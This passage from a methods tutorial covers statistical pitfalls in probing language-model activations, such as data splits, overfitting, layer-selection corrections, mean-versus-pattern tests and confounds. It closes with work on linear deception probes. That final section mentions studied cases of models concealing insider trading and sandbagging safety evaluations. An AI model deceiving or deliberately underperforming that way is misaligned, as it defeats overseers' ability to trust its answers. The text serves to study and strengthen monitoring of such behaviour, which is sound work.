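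Attention pooling can also do worse than a plain average, as *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found when training probes to reproduce a safety classifier's labels. The paper suggests that if evidence for the rarer class is itself rare, training does little to increase the probe's weight on the tokens that carry it. If a researcher tries all four rules and reports the best one, the comparison with chance must account for that selection.

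### Splitting the data

The researcher fits the probe on one part of the data and scores it on another. If variants of one prompt appear in both parts, the held-out score is misleading and can be either too high or too low. For example, if all paraphrases of a question have the same label, a probe can learn to associate the question's topic with that label and predict it for a held-out paraphrase, which raises the score.

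Matched pairs can have the opposite effect if the honest version of a question is in the training set and the deceptive version is in the test set. Their vectors are nearly alike, so a probe that has memorised the honest version tends to label the deceptive one honest too. Accuracy could then fall well below 50% on a layer with no information about honesty.

The remedy is to keep all variants of a prompt on the same side of the train-test split. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) built sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and kept each pair together with every other sentence that shared its context. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) grouped its texts by the event they described.

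When prompts are scarce, researchers usually use k-fold cross-validation. They divide the groups into $k$ parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every part has been tested. Any preprocessing that learns from the data, such as standardising the units or reducing their number, should use only the training parts.

The choice of group also determines what the result means. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, trained classifiers to tell from brain recordings whether a person was looking at something animate. Each of the 48 pictures appeared 32 times. The classifiers did better when the recordings were split at random between training and testing than when every showing of a picture was held out of training. The difference was mainly soon after the picture appeared, when the brain processes simple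 visual features. The classifiers had apparently learned, in part, what particular pictures looked like.

### Probes from centroids to small networks

The simplest probe assigns each input to the nearer of the two class centroids. This is equivalent to projecting activations onto the difference-in-means direction, $w = \hat\mu_A - \hat\mu_B$, with a threshold halfway between the centroids. The probe has no settings to tune, but it ignores correlations between units.

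Fisher's linear discriminant corrects for those correlations with

$$w = \hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu_A - \hat\mu_B),$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance within the conditions, estimated from the training data. These are the optimal weights from the two-unit example, with estimates in place of the true values. But $\hat\Sigma$ has an inverse only if there are enough inputs. With 400 inputs in two conditions, its rank is at most 398, while a layer of 4,096 units needs a rank of 4,096. Researchers therefore add a constant to the diagonal:

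$$w_\lambda = (\hat\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\hat\mu_A - \hat\mu_B).$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the difference-in-means direction, and a smaller $\lambda$ uses the correlations more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this family on truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The best probes had $\lambda$ near the average variance per unit and reached held-out AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while difference-in-means probes reached 0.60 to 0.89. Cancelling correlated noise can therefore improve a probe substantially in real layers.

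Logistic regression finds its weights by minimising a loss. With labels $y_i$ of 1 and –1, it chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises confident mistakes and the second penalises large weights. The second term is essential in high dimensions because, if some $w$ and $b$ separate the training data perfectly, doubling them always lowers the first term, so the loss has no minimum without a penalty. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the direction of $w$ approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

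The same penalty can be mild for one model and severe for another because their activations differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per unit of about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. Scale also changes with depth, so researchers usually standardise each unit or, as in *Telling FIBS*, divide each layer's activations by their typical norm.

A small nonlinear network adds a hidden layer, for example

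$$s(x) = v\cdot\max(0,\, Wx + c) + b,$$

where the maximum applies to each hidden unit separately. It can learn the exclusive-or arrangement that defeats a linear probe, but at a price in parameters: 256 hidden units on a layer of 4,096 need more than a million weights. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of written reasoning in language models, first compressed its 10,752 features to 128. Its nonlinear probes then beat linear ones by about 7 percentage points on a task with three classes, but on a task with two classes both reached about 80%.

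### Why accuracy on the training data means nothing

A linear probe with $d$ weights and a threshold can separate up to $d+1$ points in general position under any labelling. (General position means that no three points lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on.) To see why, require the probe to output exactly the label of each training input:

$$w\cdot x_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

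This is a system of $n$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns. When the points are in general position and $n \le d+1$, the equations are independent and have a solution for any labels. With 400 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, there are 400 equations and 4,097 unknowns, so a probe can reach 100% training accuracy whether the labels mark honest and deceptive answers or come from a coin toss. Even with 8,194 points, twice $d+1$, a linear probe can separate half of all possible labellings.

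A simpler probe can also overfit. Suppose 400 vectors contain only independent normal noise, and a researcher labels half of them A at random. Each vector pulls its own class centroid slightly towards itself. This small pull adds up over 4,096 units, so the difference-in-means probe classifies about 99.9% of its training vectors correctly, though it would be right only half the time on new vectors.

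When Grootswagers and colleagues tested a classifier on the same brain data they had trained it on, it predicted the type of picture better than chance before the picture appeared.

### Comparing the score with chance

Suppose a probe classifies 60 of 100 held-out cases correctly, with equally many from each condition. If it were guessing and the cases were independent, the probability of at least 60 correct would be

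$$\sum_{k=60}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 0.028.$$

This is the one-sided p-value, and it is below the usual 5% level. By chance alone, an AUROC has mean 0.5 and variance $(n_A+n_B+1)/(12\,n_A n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of held-out cases in each condition. With 50 cases in each, the standard deviation is about 0.058, so an AUROC must exceed roughly 0.595 to reach the 5% level.

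Both calculations assume a fixed probe and independent test cases. Cross-validation breaks the first assumption because the training sets overlap and every case is used both to train and to test. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise and found that the AUROC varied 20% to 31% more than the formula predicts. Repeating the cross-validation with five random splits does not give five independent results either, and treating them as independent produced false positives 22% to 37% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

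A permutation test avoids these formulas. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the labels, reruns the analysis and records the score. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels. With matched pairs, the shuffle should swap the two labels within randomly chosen pairs, because the pairs are the independent units of the experiment.

Refitting a probe thousands of times can be slow, so *Excess Separability* (2026) uses ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on the weights. Its predictions are a fixed matrix times the labels. Once that matrix is computed, each shuffle of the labels takes a single multiplication, whereas logistic regression would have to be refitted each time.

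### Correcting for the best of 32 layers

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one. If a model had 32 layers with no information about the label, and their results were independent, the probability that at least one would get 60 or more of 100 cases right is

$$1 - (1 - 0.028)^{32} \approx 0.60.$$

The best of the 32 would average about 60. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% raises the required score from 59 to 66.

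Layers of one network are not independent, though. Each adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers tend to get the same cases right and wrong. If all 32 gave identical results, there would in effect be one test, and 59 would still be enough. The correct threshold lies somewhere between, and a permutation test can find it:

1. Score every layer with the real labels and note the highest score, $M$.
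2. Shuffle the labels once and use the same shuffled labels for every layer.
3. Refit and rescore all the layers, and note the highest score, $M_k$.
4. Repeat the last two steps $K$ times.

The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : M_k \ge M\}}{K + 1}.$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so the lowest p-value that 999 shuffles can give is 0.001. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the correlations between layers. Any other choice the researcher made by looking at scores, such as the pooling rule, should also be repeated for each shuffle.

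*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applies this correction to comparisons between networks, where the search covers every pair of layers. It shows that deeper models can look more alike simply because they have more pairs to search.

The correction makes a real effect harder to detect. A layer with a true accuracy of 60% would reach the uncorrected threshold of 59 out of 100 about 62% of the time, but would reach the corrected threshold of 66 only about 13% of the time. Choosing the layer in advance avoids the need for the correction. *Large language models underrepresent malice* did something close to this by choosing its layers in a pilot study and registering them before the main study.

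### Estimating accuracy at the chosen layer

A permutation test on the maximum accuracy across layers tests whether any layer does better than chance, but the reported accuracy is still too high on average if the researcher chose the layer by its test score. Nested cross-validation avoids this bias by running a second cross-validation within each training set to choose the layer, then scoring only that layer on the held-out data.

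Choosing the layer on the test data can inflate the reported peak, by amounts that vary widely between studies. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), on networks trained on recordings of electrical brain activity, found an average inflation of 0.034 and a worst case of 0.191. The inflation was only 0.001 to 0.019 in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found it negligible. It is probably larger when test sets are small and scores vary sharply between layers.

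Nested selection also shows how well the data identify a best layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated it over 50 splits, choosing among eight late layers. Layer 30 came first most often, but in only 16 splits, and layer 29 came first in 13. These results do not show that the model represents correctness specifically at layer 30.

A layer chosen using validation data may work poorly on other data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of an 80-layer model for two probes. Those layers gave weak or near-chance results on most of the other tests, so the main results use later layers chosen using role-play data.

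### Tests that need no classifier

If the question is only whether the two conditions differ, a researcher can test the difference directly. Hotelling's T-squared compares the centroids while allowing for correlated noise:

$$T^2 = \frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,(\hat\mu_A - \hat\mu_B)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\mu_A - \hat\mu_B).$$

Hotelling's $T^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the sample centroids, multiplied by a factor that grows with the sample size. Like the linear discriminant, it can't be computed when units outnumber inputs, because the estimated covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ then has no inverse. High-dimensional versions add a constant to the diagonal of $\hat\Sigma$ or ignore the correlations between units, and compute p-values by shuffling the labels.

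Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues argue in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) that direct tests usually detect a difference more reliably than a classifier's accuracy does. They compared the two methods on brain scans of people listening to voices and other sounds, with 40 trials per person. The direct test found 1,232 regions that distinguished voices from other sounds, and the accuracy test found 441.

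Accuracy loses information by ignoring each case's distance from the threshold, so with 40 trials it can change only in steps of 2.5 percentage points. Holding out test data loses more by leaving fewer cases for fitting. Rosenblatt and colleagues used the theory in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) to deduce that, in large samples with half the data held out, Fisher's discriminant needs at least 6.3 times as many cases as Hotelling's test to detect a difference equally often. The 2016 paper itself concludes more mildly that accuracy is as good as any test in how its power scales with the data, but may lose a constant factor, which matters most in small samples.

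Direct tests may not keep their full advantage on network layers. In the simulations by Rosenblatt and colleagues, they were not clearly better when the difference lay along directions with little noise, and regularisation could hide that difference. The large gain that Sadeghi and Becker got from the covariance adjustment suggests that useful differences in language models often lie along such directions.

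Accuracy is still the right measure when someone plans to use the classifier, for example to monitor a deployed model. A test of centroids also misses conditions that differ only in the exclusive-or arrangement. Kernel two-sample tests, which compare the distributions in a transformed space, can detect such differences without a classifier.

#### Cross-validated distance

The plain estimate of the Mahalanobis distance is biased upwards because sample centroids differ by chance and squaring makes every chance difference positive. Hai and Li give an example with 768 units and 300 inputs in which the true distance is 0 and the plain estimate is 3.24.

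The cross-validated version divides the inputs into two halves and combines them:

$$\hat D^2 = \hat\Delta_1^\top\,\hat\Sigma_1^{-1}\,\hat\Delta_2.$$

Here $\hat\Delta_1$ and $\hat\Delta_2$ are the centroid differences in the two halves, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ is a regularised covariance from the first half. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so their products are negative as often as positive and average to about zero. In the same example, using separate halves lowered the estimated distance to 0.50.

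Unlike AUROC, the distance has no upper limit, so it can show that one layer separates the conditions much more widely than another even when both have an AUROC of 1.00. Under normal noise, a distance of 4 already gives an AUROC above 0.997.

#### Representational similarity analysis

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), the researcher computes the dissimilarity between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, for example as one minus their correlation, and puts the results in a matrix. If the layer encodes whether an answer is honest, the vectors for two honest answers should tend to be more alike than those for an honest and a deceptive one. To test this, the researcher correlates the matrix with a second one that has 0 for pairs from the same condition and 1 for the others. The 79,800 pairs among 400 answers are not independent, so the significance test has to shuffle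 the answers' labels rather than the individual matrix entries.

RSA can also compare systems whose units don't correspond, because it uses only the relations between inputs. Neuroscientists have used it to match brain recordings from different kinds of scanner, and it works equally well for two separately trained networks. But RSA usually weights every unit equally when measuring dissimilarity, so if topic accounts for most of the differences between answers, it can miss a difference in honesty that a fitted probe would find.

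### What a layer-by-layer curve shows

Plotting the score against depth gives a layer curve, which shows how well one kind of probe, with one pooling rule and one set of prompts, can predict the label from each layer. A rise means that the information has become easier for that probe to use. The score can level off even if later layers are no longer processing the information, because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream usually remains there. It can also fall without the network having erased the information, since later layers may have made the label harder to read by adding other content along the same directions.

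*Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens, 2026) illustrates how much detail such curves support. Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on the layers of four models, using 215 prompts from 16 task categories, or about 13 per category. Some categories, including spatial navigation and logical reasoning, could be decoded at earlier layers than others. Bouwens draws conclusions only about early, middle and late phases, and declines to rank individual layers.

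One reason is sample size. With 16 categories, the study had an 80% chance of detecting agreement between two models' rankings only if the true correlation was about 0.65. The rankings also depended heavily on preprocessing. Rankings from standardised activations, the default, had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with those from raw activations and 0.101 with those from vectors scaled to the same length. Neither change affects the model, so the exact order of the categories reflects the analysis more than the network. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of word properties such as frequency, likewise found that the layer where a property seemed most accessible depended on how the vectors were extracted.

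Some features of a curve come from the architecture, since even random layers can make a label easier to read. Comparing the curve with that of an identical network with random weights helps identify these features. In the EEG study, the largest advantage of an intermediate layer over the final one was 0.202. The untrained network's curve followed the same course, so training could not explain the difference.

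## What it means when the two tests disagree

A researcher who runs a mean-level test and a pattern test on the same layer can get four combinations of results. None of them shows by itself how the layer encodes the variable.

| Mean-level test | Pattern test | What the result supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | the conditions differ, and part of the difference is in the overall level | whether the pattern differs in anything besides its level |
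| negative | positive | the conditions differ in a way that mostly cancels in the average, or is small relative to the average's noise | whether one variable or several cause the difference |
| positive | negative | the overall level differs | whether the probe had enough data |
| negative | negative | any difference is too small for these tests and this many inputs | whether more data, another layer or a nonlinear probe would find one |

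When only the average test succeeds, there is usually a problem with the probe. The layer average is a linear score, so with unlimited data the best linear probe would classify at least as well. If the probe does worse, the likely causes are too few inputs, a badly chosen penalty or preprocessing that removed the average. Refitting the probe on half the training data can help show whether it had too few inputs. If the score drops, more data would probably raise the full-data score further.

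When both tests are negative, the conclusion depends on the sample size. A probe that gets 50 of 100 held-out cases right has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%, so a modest real effect is still possible. It helps to run the same procedure on a label that the layer almost certainly carries, such as the language of the prompt, because if that fails too, the procedure is at fault.

The first step is to check that the two tests really disagree. Suppose a probe classifies 60 of 100 held-out answers correctly and a threshold on the layer average classifies 55 correctly. The one-sided p-values are 0.028 and 0.18, so only the probe passes the 5% level. But both tests used the same answers. If both were right on 45, the probe alone on 15 and the average alone on 10, the comparison depends on the 25 answers that only one test got right. Two equally accurate tests would produce a split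 at least as uneven as 15 to 10 about 42% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the probe is better.

Hebart and Baker (2017) argue in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function* that the two tests are also interpreted differently. In activation-based analysis, researchers take a stronger response as a sign that a region is more involved in the process under study, whereas in information-based analysis any measurable difference counts as information. Pattern analysis also relies on classifiers developed for prediction, where the source of the information hardly matters.

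Their example is a 2006 competition to predict people's ratings of film segments from brain scans, won by data scientists who acknowledged knowing little about the brain. Many of the voxels the winning classifier relied on were in the fluid-filled ventricles and other places associated with physiological noise, so it may have been exploiting head motion. That is fine for prediction as long as the same cue is present wherever people use the predictor. For someone studying brain function, head motion is a confound even if it correlates perfectly with the ratings. Similarly, a probe can be useful for flagging deceptive answers even if it relies on a cue that merely accompanies deception, but that cue would confound a claim about how the model represents deception.

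### Patterns with no detectable difference in averages

In Kriegeskorte and Bandettini's simulated region, only the joint test on all the voxels found a difference, so it is a clear case of the pattern-only outcome. *Analyzing for pattern-information, not regional-average activation*, a page from the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, adds that no single voxel would reach significance even without correcting for the number of tests. The joint test still gives p < 0.05 because many small differences add up. A toy simulation like this shows that the outcome is possible, but not how common it is.

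Real data from infants come close to the same result. *Decoding the infant mind* (Emberson, Zinszer and colleagues, 2017) used near-infrared spectroscopy, which measures blood oxygen in the cortex with light sent through the scalp. Eighteen infants, about six months old, saw faces while hearing music in some blocks and dimmed fireworks while hearing words in others. The analysis used 10 channels, each covering about two square centimetres of cortex.

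To decode each infant's patterns, the researchers averaged the patterns of the other 17 infants for each condition. They then chose the labelling of the left-out infant's two patterns that gave the higher total correlation with those averages. This method labelled 13 of the 18 infants correctly, or 72% (p = 0.048, permutation test), though the paper later reports an accuracy above 75%. No single channel differed significantly between the conditions after correction for ten tests.

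The two tests disagree less sharply than they seem to. Three of the ten channels differed at the uncorrected 5% level, and the decoding result only just passed that level. Accuracy on single trials was 60% for one condition and 57% for the other, neither significantly above chance. Infant-level decoding also fell to chance when the researchers included the first seconds of the response.

The result is still more informative than most because of two features of the design. First, a Pearson correlation subtracts each pattern's mean over channels and divides by its spread, so the overall level of activity cannot have contributed to the result. Second, the reference patterns came from other infants, so the difference between the conditions must have had a similar pattern across channels in many infants.

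In a second dataset, where infants either saw a picture or heard a sound, decoding was right for 17 of 19 infants, and four channels differed significantly between the conditions after correction. One of the three channels that contributed most to decoding did not differ even before correction, so the two methods also gave different results about where the information was.

### One variable with uneven effects

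A pattern-only result does not necessarily mean that the region has a multidimensional code, in which several variables are encoded in different combinations of voxels. *What Do Differences Between Multi-voxel and Univariate Analysis Mean?* (Davis, LaRocque and colleagues, 2014) used simulations to examine the effects of variation between subjects, voxels and trials. Pattern tests were sensitive to variation between voxels in the size of a condition's effect, even when every voxel coded the same linear relationship. They were not sensitive to variation between subjects in a region's mean activation, which is the main source of variation in many conventional group tests. Davis and colleagues concluded that a disagreement between the tests does not indicate how many dimensions the code has.

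A small calculation shows why uneven effects matter. Let $z$ be 1 for deceptive answers and 0 for honest ones, and suppose that unit $i$ of a layer responds as

$$x_i = b_i z + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is normal and independent across units, with standard deviation 1. Everything the layer encodes here is the single variable $z$. Let $\beta$ be the mean of the effects $b_i$ over the layer's $d$ units and $\tau$ their standard deviation. The layer averages differ by $\beta$ and have noise of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so they are $\sqrt{d}\,|\beta|$ standard deviations apart. The centroids are $\sqrt{d(\beta^2+\tau^2)}$ apart. For 100 units, this gives:

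| Mean effect $\beta$ | Spread $\tau$ | Accuracy of the average | Accuracy of the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 93% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 69% | 93% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 50% | 93% |

The layer encodes the same variable equally well in the first row, which is the ideal case for averaging, and in the last row, where only the pattern test detects it. The rows differ only in how the effect is spread over the units.

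Variation between subjects can also make the two tests disagree in a group study. Suppose 20 people's regional averages rise by a mean of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between people. The t-statistic is $0.2/(0.6/\sqrt{20}) \approx 1.5$, which is not significant, although the two conditions might be easy to tell apart in each person. The fMRI study *Neural correlates of kinematic features of passive finger movement* gives high variability between subjects as a reason a conventional analysis may miss an effect.

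A researcher needs at least three conditions to show that a code has more than one dimension, because the difference between two centroids is always a single vector. Honest, evasive and deceptive answers, for example, give three centroids, which should fall on a line if the layer encodes one variable linearly and otherwise form a triangle. Sampling noise alone will pull the estimated centroids off the line, so the researcher must check whether the same departure appears in held-out data. Even a departure that recurs could come from a single variable that affects the units nonlinearly.

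Noise can also explain a disagreement. *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences*, a study of brain activity in tasks that need cognitive control, found that most of the trial-to-trial fluctuation in an example region of the prefrontal cortex lay along one dimension. The weights of the conventional analysis pointed mainly along that dimension, while the weights of the pattern analysis were least aligned with it. An average can therefore contain a real difference but fail to reveal it, because it also includes most of the noise.

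A classifier can succeed when the two centroids coincide. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, a study of the visual cortex, notes that a linear classifier can separate two conditions purely because their noise covaries differently across voxels. The theorem about equal centroids allows this because it does not cover accuracy. As a control, the researchers subtracted each condition's centroid from its training patterns, which left only the difference in covariance, and gave the result to their classifier. The same check works on a network layer. If a probe still beats chance after the subtraction, its original success may be partly due to a difference in covariance between the classes.

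### Opposite effects that count as agreement

Suppose a brain region responds more strongly to condition A than to condition B in ten people, and less strongly, by the same amount, in ten others. A group test of averages shows no effect because the signed differences average to zero. A classifier fitted separately to each person learns the direction that holds for that person, so it is equally accurate for all twenty, and the group's mean accuracy is well above chance.

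In *What's in a pattern?* (2016), Gilron, Rosenblatt and colleagues call the test of signed differences directional and the test of accuracies non-directional. They point out that researchers moved from directional to non-directional tests with little discussion when they adopted pattern analysis. Few would accept a non-directional test for a single voxel, because an effect that is positive in half the people and negative in the rest is hard to interpret.

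One study applied both kinds of test to brain scans of 20 people who heard voices and other sounds, taking clusters of 27 neighbouring voxels at a time. In the directional version, each person contributed a vector of differences between the two conditions, and the test checked whether the mean of these vectors differed from zero. In the non-directional version, each person contributed one unsigned measure of how far apart the conditions were. The two versions identified sets of brain regions that only partly overlapped. Researchers have a similar choice with classifiers. They can fit one to each person's data and average the accuracies, or train one on some people and test it on others, which succeeds only if the two groups share a pattern.

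A pattern test can be positive because the conditions differ in something other than the variable of interest. *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis* (Todd, Nystrom and Cohen, 2013) showed that common forms of pattern analysis let in confounds that the conventional group analysis eliminates. For example, suppose people follow one of two rules, and some respond more slowly under the first rule while others respond more slowly under the second. The effects of reaction time tend to cancel in a group average, but a classifier trained on each person's data can use them. Todd and colleagues suggest that confounds may explain some of the studies in which only the pattern test was positive. When they adjusted for reaction time in their own data, their classifier became less accurate at identifying which of two rules people were following.

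Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In a 2014 reply, Woolgar, Golland and Bode agreed that summaries that ignore the direction of an effect make pattern analysis sensitive to such confounds, but found that reaction time made a negligible difference to decoding rules in their own data. In a passage quoted in Discover magazine, Todd and colleagues limit their objection to the claim that a brain region represents some information, and accept that its activity can predict behaviour.

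The same problem arises when AI researchers refit a probe for each dataset and average the scores. Suppose deception raises the activation of one unit by two standard deviations on trivia questions and lowers it by two on coding tasks. A probe fitted to that unit on each dataset is 84% accurate, so the average score is also 84%. But a probe trained on the trivia questions classifies only 16% of the coding answers correctly, and one trained on an equal mix of both learns nothing from this unit. The separate probes may have detected answer length rather than deception, if deceptive answers were longer in one dataset and shorter in the other.

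Refitting the weights on each dataset is fine if the claim is only that the label can be decoded in each one. To claim that the model has a direction for deception, a researcher needs one set of weights that works in all of them. The natural test is to train on some datasets and score on the rest. An accuracy far below 50% on those held-out datasets shows that the direction has reversed, and the researcher should report it instead of flipping the sign.

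The layers of one model share the coordinates of the residual stream, so a researcher can check whether probes at two depths agree by computing the cosine between their weights. The units of separately trained models don't correspond, so the signs of their probe weights can't be compared. If refitted probes succeed in ten models, that supports the claim that each model makes the label linearly readable somehow. Testing whether they do it in a similar way would require a method such as RSA.

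### Testing the average alone and the pattern without it

When both tests are positive, the probe may have learned little more than the overall activation level. Johnson and Johnson checked for this in *Decoding individual natural scene representations during perception and imagery* (2014) by repeating their analysis on transformed data. People in a scanner looked at or imagined one of four memorised pictures (a beach, a desert, a field or a house). A classifier using 640 voxels from regions that respond more to scenes than to faces identified the picture with an AUROC of about 0.63 when people saw it and 0.56 when they imagined it. Two experiments, with 16 and 12 participants, gave almost identical figures.

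The controls gave the classifier three different inputs: the mean activation over voxels as its only feature, the full pattern with each trial's mean subtracted, and the pattern after standardising across voxels within each trial, which also equalises its spread. The mean alone was often at chance where the full pattern had succeeded, and where it did beat chance it almost always did worse than the full pattern. Removing the mean, with or without standardising, made a negligible difference. So the mean was occasionally informative, but it added little that the rest of the pattern did not already contain. (The researchers had standardised each trial's image of the brain beforehand, so fluctuations in overall brain activity were already gone.)

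These results do not show how many variables the pattern encodes, because subtracting the mean removes only the part of an effect that is the same in every voxel. If a general rise in activity changes four voxels by 1, 2, 3 and 2, their mean rises by 2, and subtracting it leaves changes of −1, 0, 1 and 0. A classifier can still use these changes, even though they come from a single variable that affects the voxels unevenly. Davis and colleagues warned about this case.

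Subtracting the mean can also make unchanged units appear to change. If the activations go from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (5, 1, 1, 1), only the first unit has changed. Subtracting each vector's mean turns these into (0, 0, 0, 0) and (3, –1, –1, –1), so all four units seem to have changed. The transformed data therefore don't reliably show which units carry the information. Standardising also removes differences in strength, so (1, 3, 1, 3) and (1, 5, 1, 5) both become (–1, 1, –1, 1).

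Neuroscientists also use a different subtraction with a confusingly similar name. "Subtracting the mean pattern" removes each voxel's mean over all conditions, whereas the control above removes each trial's mean over all voxels. Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated the responses of 100 voxels to faces and houses in two halves of an experiment in *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*. The patterns for faces had a correlation of 0.7 across the halves. All the other correlations, including the one between the house patterns in the two halves, were 0.3, so there was no reliable signal specific to houses.

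With only two conditions, subtracting the mean pattern turns the face pattern $F$ into $(F-H)/2$ and the house pattern $H$ into $(H-F)/2$. One is now the exact negative of the other. If all the patterns have equal variance, the correlation across halves becomes

$$\frac{0.7 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.3}{2 - 2(0.3)} \approx 0.29$$

for faces with faces and also for houses with houses, and –0.29 for faces with houses. The region now appears to respond as reliably to houses as to faces, and to have opposite patterns for them. Both appearances are products of the subtraction. Garrido and colleagues found that conclusions about whether two conditions can be told apart survive it, but conclusions about similarity or reliability do not. This also affects RSA on network activations, where centring each unit over all inputs is an easy step to add without noticing its consequences.

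### Running the controls on a language model layer

The procedure for a language model needs only the grid of activations that a pattern test already uses, with one row per input and one column per unit.

1. Fix the layer, the token position and the pooling rule, then save the grid.
2. Make three more versions of it: the mean of each row as a single column, the grid with each row's mean subtracted, and the grid with each row also divided by its standard deviation.
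3. Fit the same kind of probe to all four versions, using the same training and test splits and the same label shuffles, and choose the penalty for each version within its training data.
4. Compare the scores on the same held-out inputs.

The operations on rows should come before any standardising of columns, because standardising columns gives more weight to units with small variation and so changes what the average means. If the input is a mean over tokens, subtracting the mean over units gives the same result before or after pooling. Dividing by the standard deviation gives different results before and after pooling, so a report should state the order.

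The useful controls depend on the normalisation step. In the residual stream of a LayerNorm model, the most relevant control is the probe fitted to activations standardised across units, because LayerNorm passes these same values to the next layer, apart from a gain and bias. The mean-only score doesn't show what the network can use there, and it must be at chance if the software has centred the weights. In an RMSNorm model, or among the neurons of an MLP, both the mean-only and the mean-subtracted probes are worth fitting.

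In a wide layer, the mean-subtracted control is also a weak test. Subtracting the mean removes one dimension out of 4,096, and removing any other single dimension would usually cause a probe to lose almost nothing, so the score should stay about the same. The mean-only score is more informative, but it needs a baseline because an arbitrary direction can also pick up a small part of a large difference between centroids. A researcher can project the activations onto, say, 1,000 random directions, fit a threshold to each, and see where the layer average ranks among them. If it ranks in the middle, the average has no special role in how the layer separates the conditions.

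The evidence for these controls comes from brain imaging, and it is unclear whether anyone has directly compared a layer average with a probe on a safety-relevant variable. The angles that Gupta and colleagues measured suggest that the probe would easily outperform the average on most residual streams, but they do not establish this for any particular pair of conditions. Researchers who have saved activations for a deception probe could make the comparison for their own model by reporting the mean-only AUROC beside the probe's.

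## Separating the safety variable from what varies with it

A probe's greater sensitivity is also a problem, because the probe can use any consistent difference between two sets of activations, including differences the researcher did not mean to study. If the deceptive answers in a dataset also follow a different instruction from the honest ones, a probe trained to detect deception may detect the instruction instead.

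Suppose deception moves a layer's activations by one standard deviation of the noise along one direction, and an instruction to deceive moves them by three along a perpendicular direction. The noise is normal, independent and equally large along both. In the training data the deception and the instruction always occur together, so the best linear probe weights the two directions 1 to 3. Its mean score is then $(1 + 9)/\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ standard deviations higher for deceptive answers than for honest ones. Without the instruction the difference shrinks to $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.3$, and if the instruction accompanies the honest answers instead, it becomes $(1 - 9)/\sqrt{10} \approx -2.5$. For normal scores whose means differ by $D$ standard deviations, the AUROC is $\Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$.

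| Test data | AUROC of the fitted probe | AUROC using the deception direction alone |
|---|---|---|
| instruction accompanies deception, as in training | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| no instruction | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| instruction accompanies honesty | 0.04 | 0.76 |

Held-out answers from the same dataset belong in the top row, where relying on the instruction appears to help the probe. In the bottom row the cue is reversed, so the AUROC falls far below 0.5, the score of a probe that had found nothing relevant.

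### What matched pairs leave unmatched

Much recent work on deception probes starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. They trained a probe on pairs in which the same true statement follows an honest or a dishonest instruction, a design that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* later borrowed. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), which reuses the method, gives a statement of the Eiffel Tower's location as an example. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, reports that the original probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on much richer scenarios, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest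 answers as deceptive.

Both members of a pair contain the same answer, so the probe can't be using the answer's topic, length, wording or truth. It could still be detecting the instruction rather than the safety variable, because the instruction affects the activations at the answer's tokens even when the probe is given none from the prompt.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports some evidence that such probes do detect the instruction. In its tests, Gemma 3 models were told to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. In 29–41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction, so it may not have lied. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe distinguished honest answers from actual lies with an AUROC of 1.000, and from correct answers given under the deceptive instruction with an AUROC of 0.998. The paper concludes that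 the probe detects the deceptive prompt and not whether the model lied. That is probably right, but both figures are at or near the maximum, so they would look the same even if the probe scored lies somewhat higher than correct answers given under the deceptive instruction. A sharper test would compare those two groups directly.

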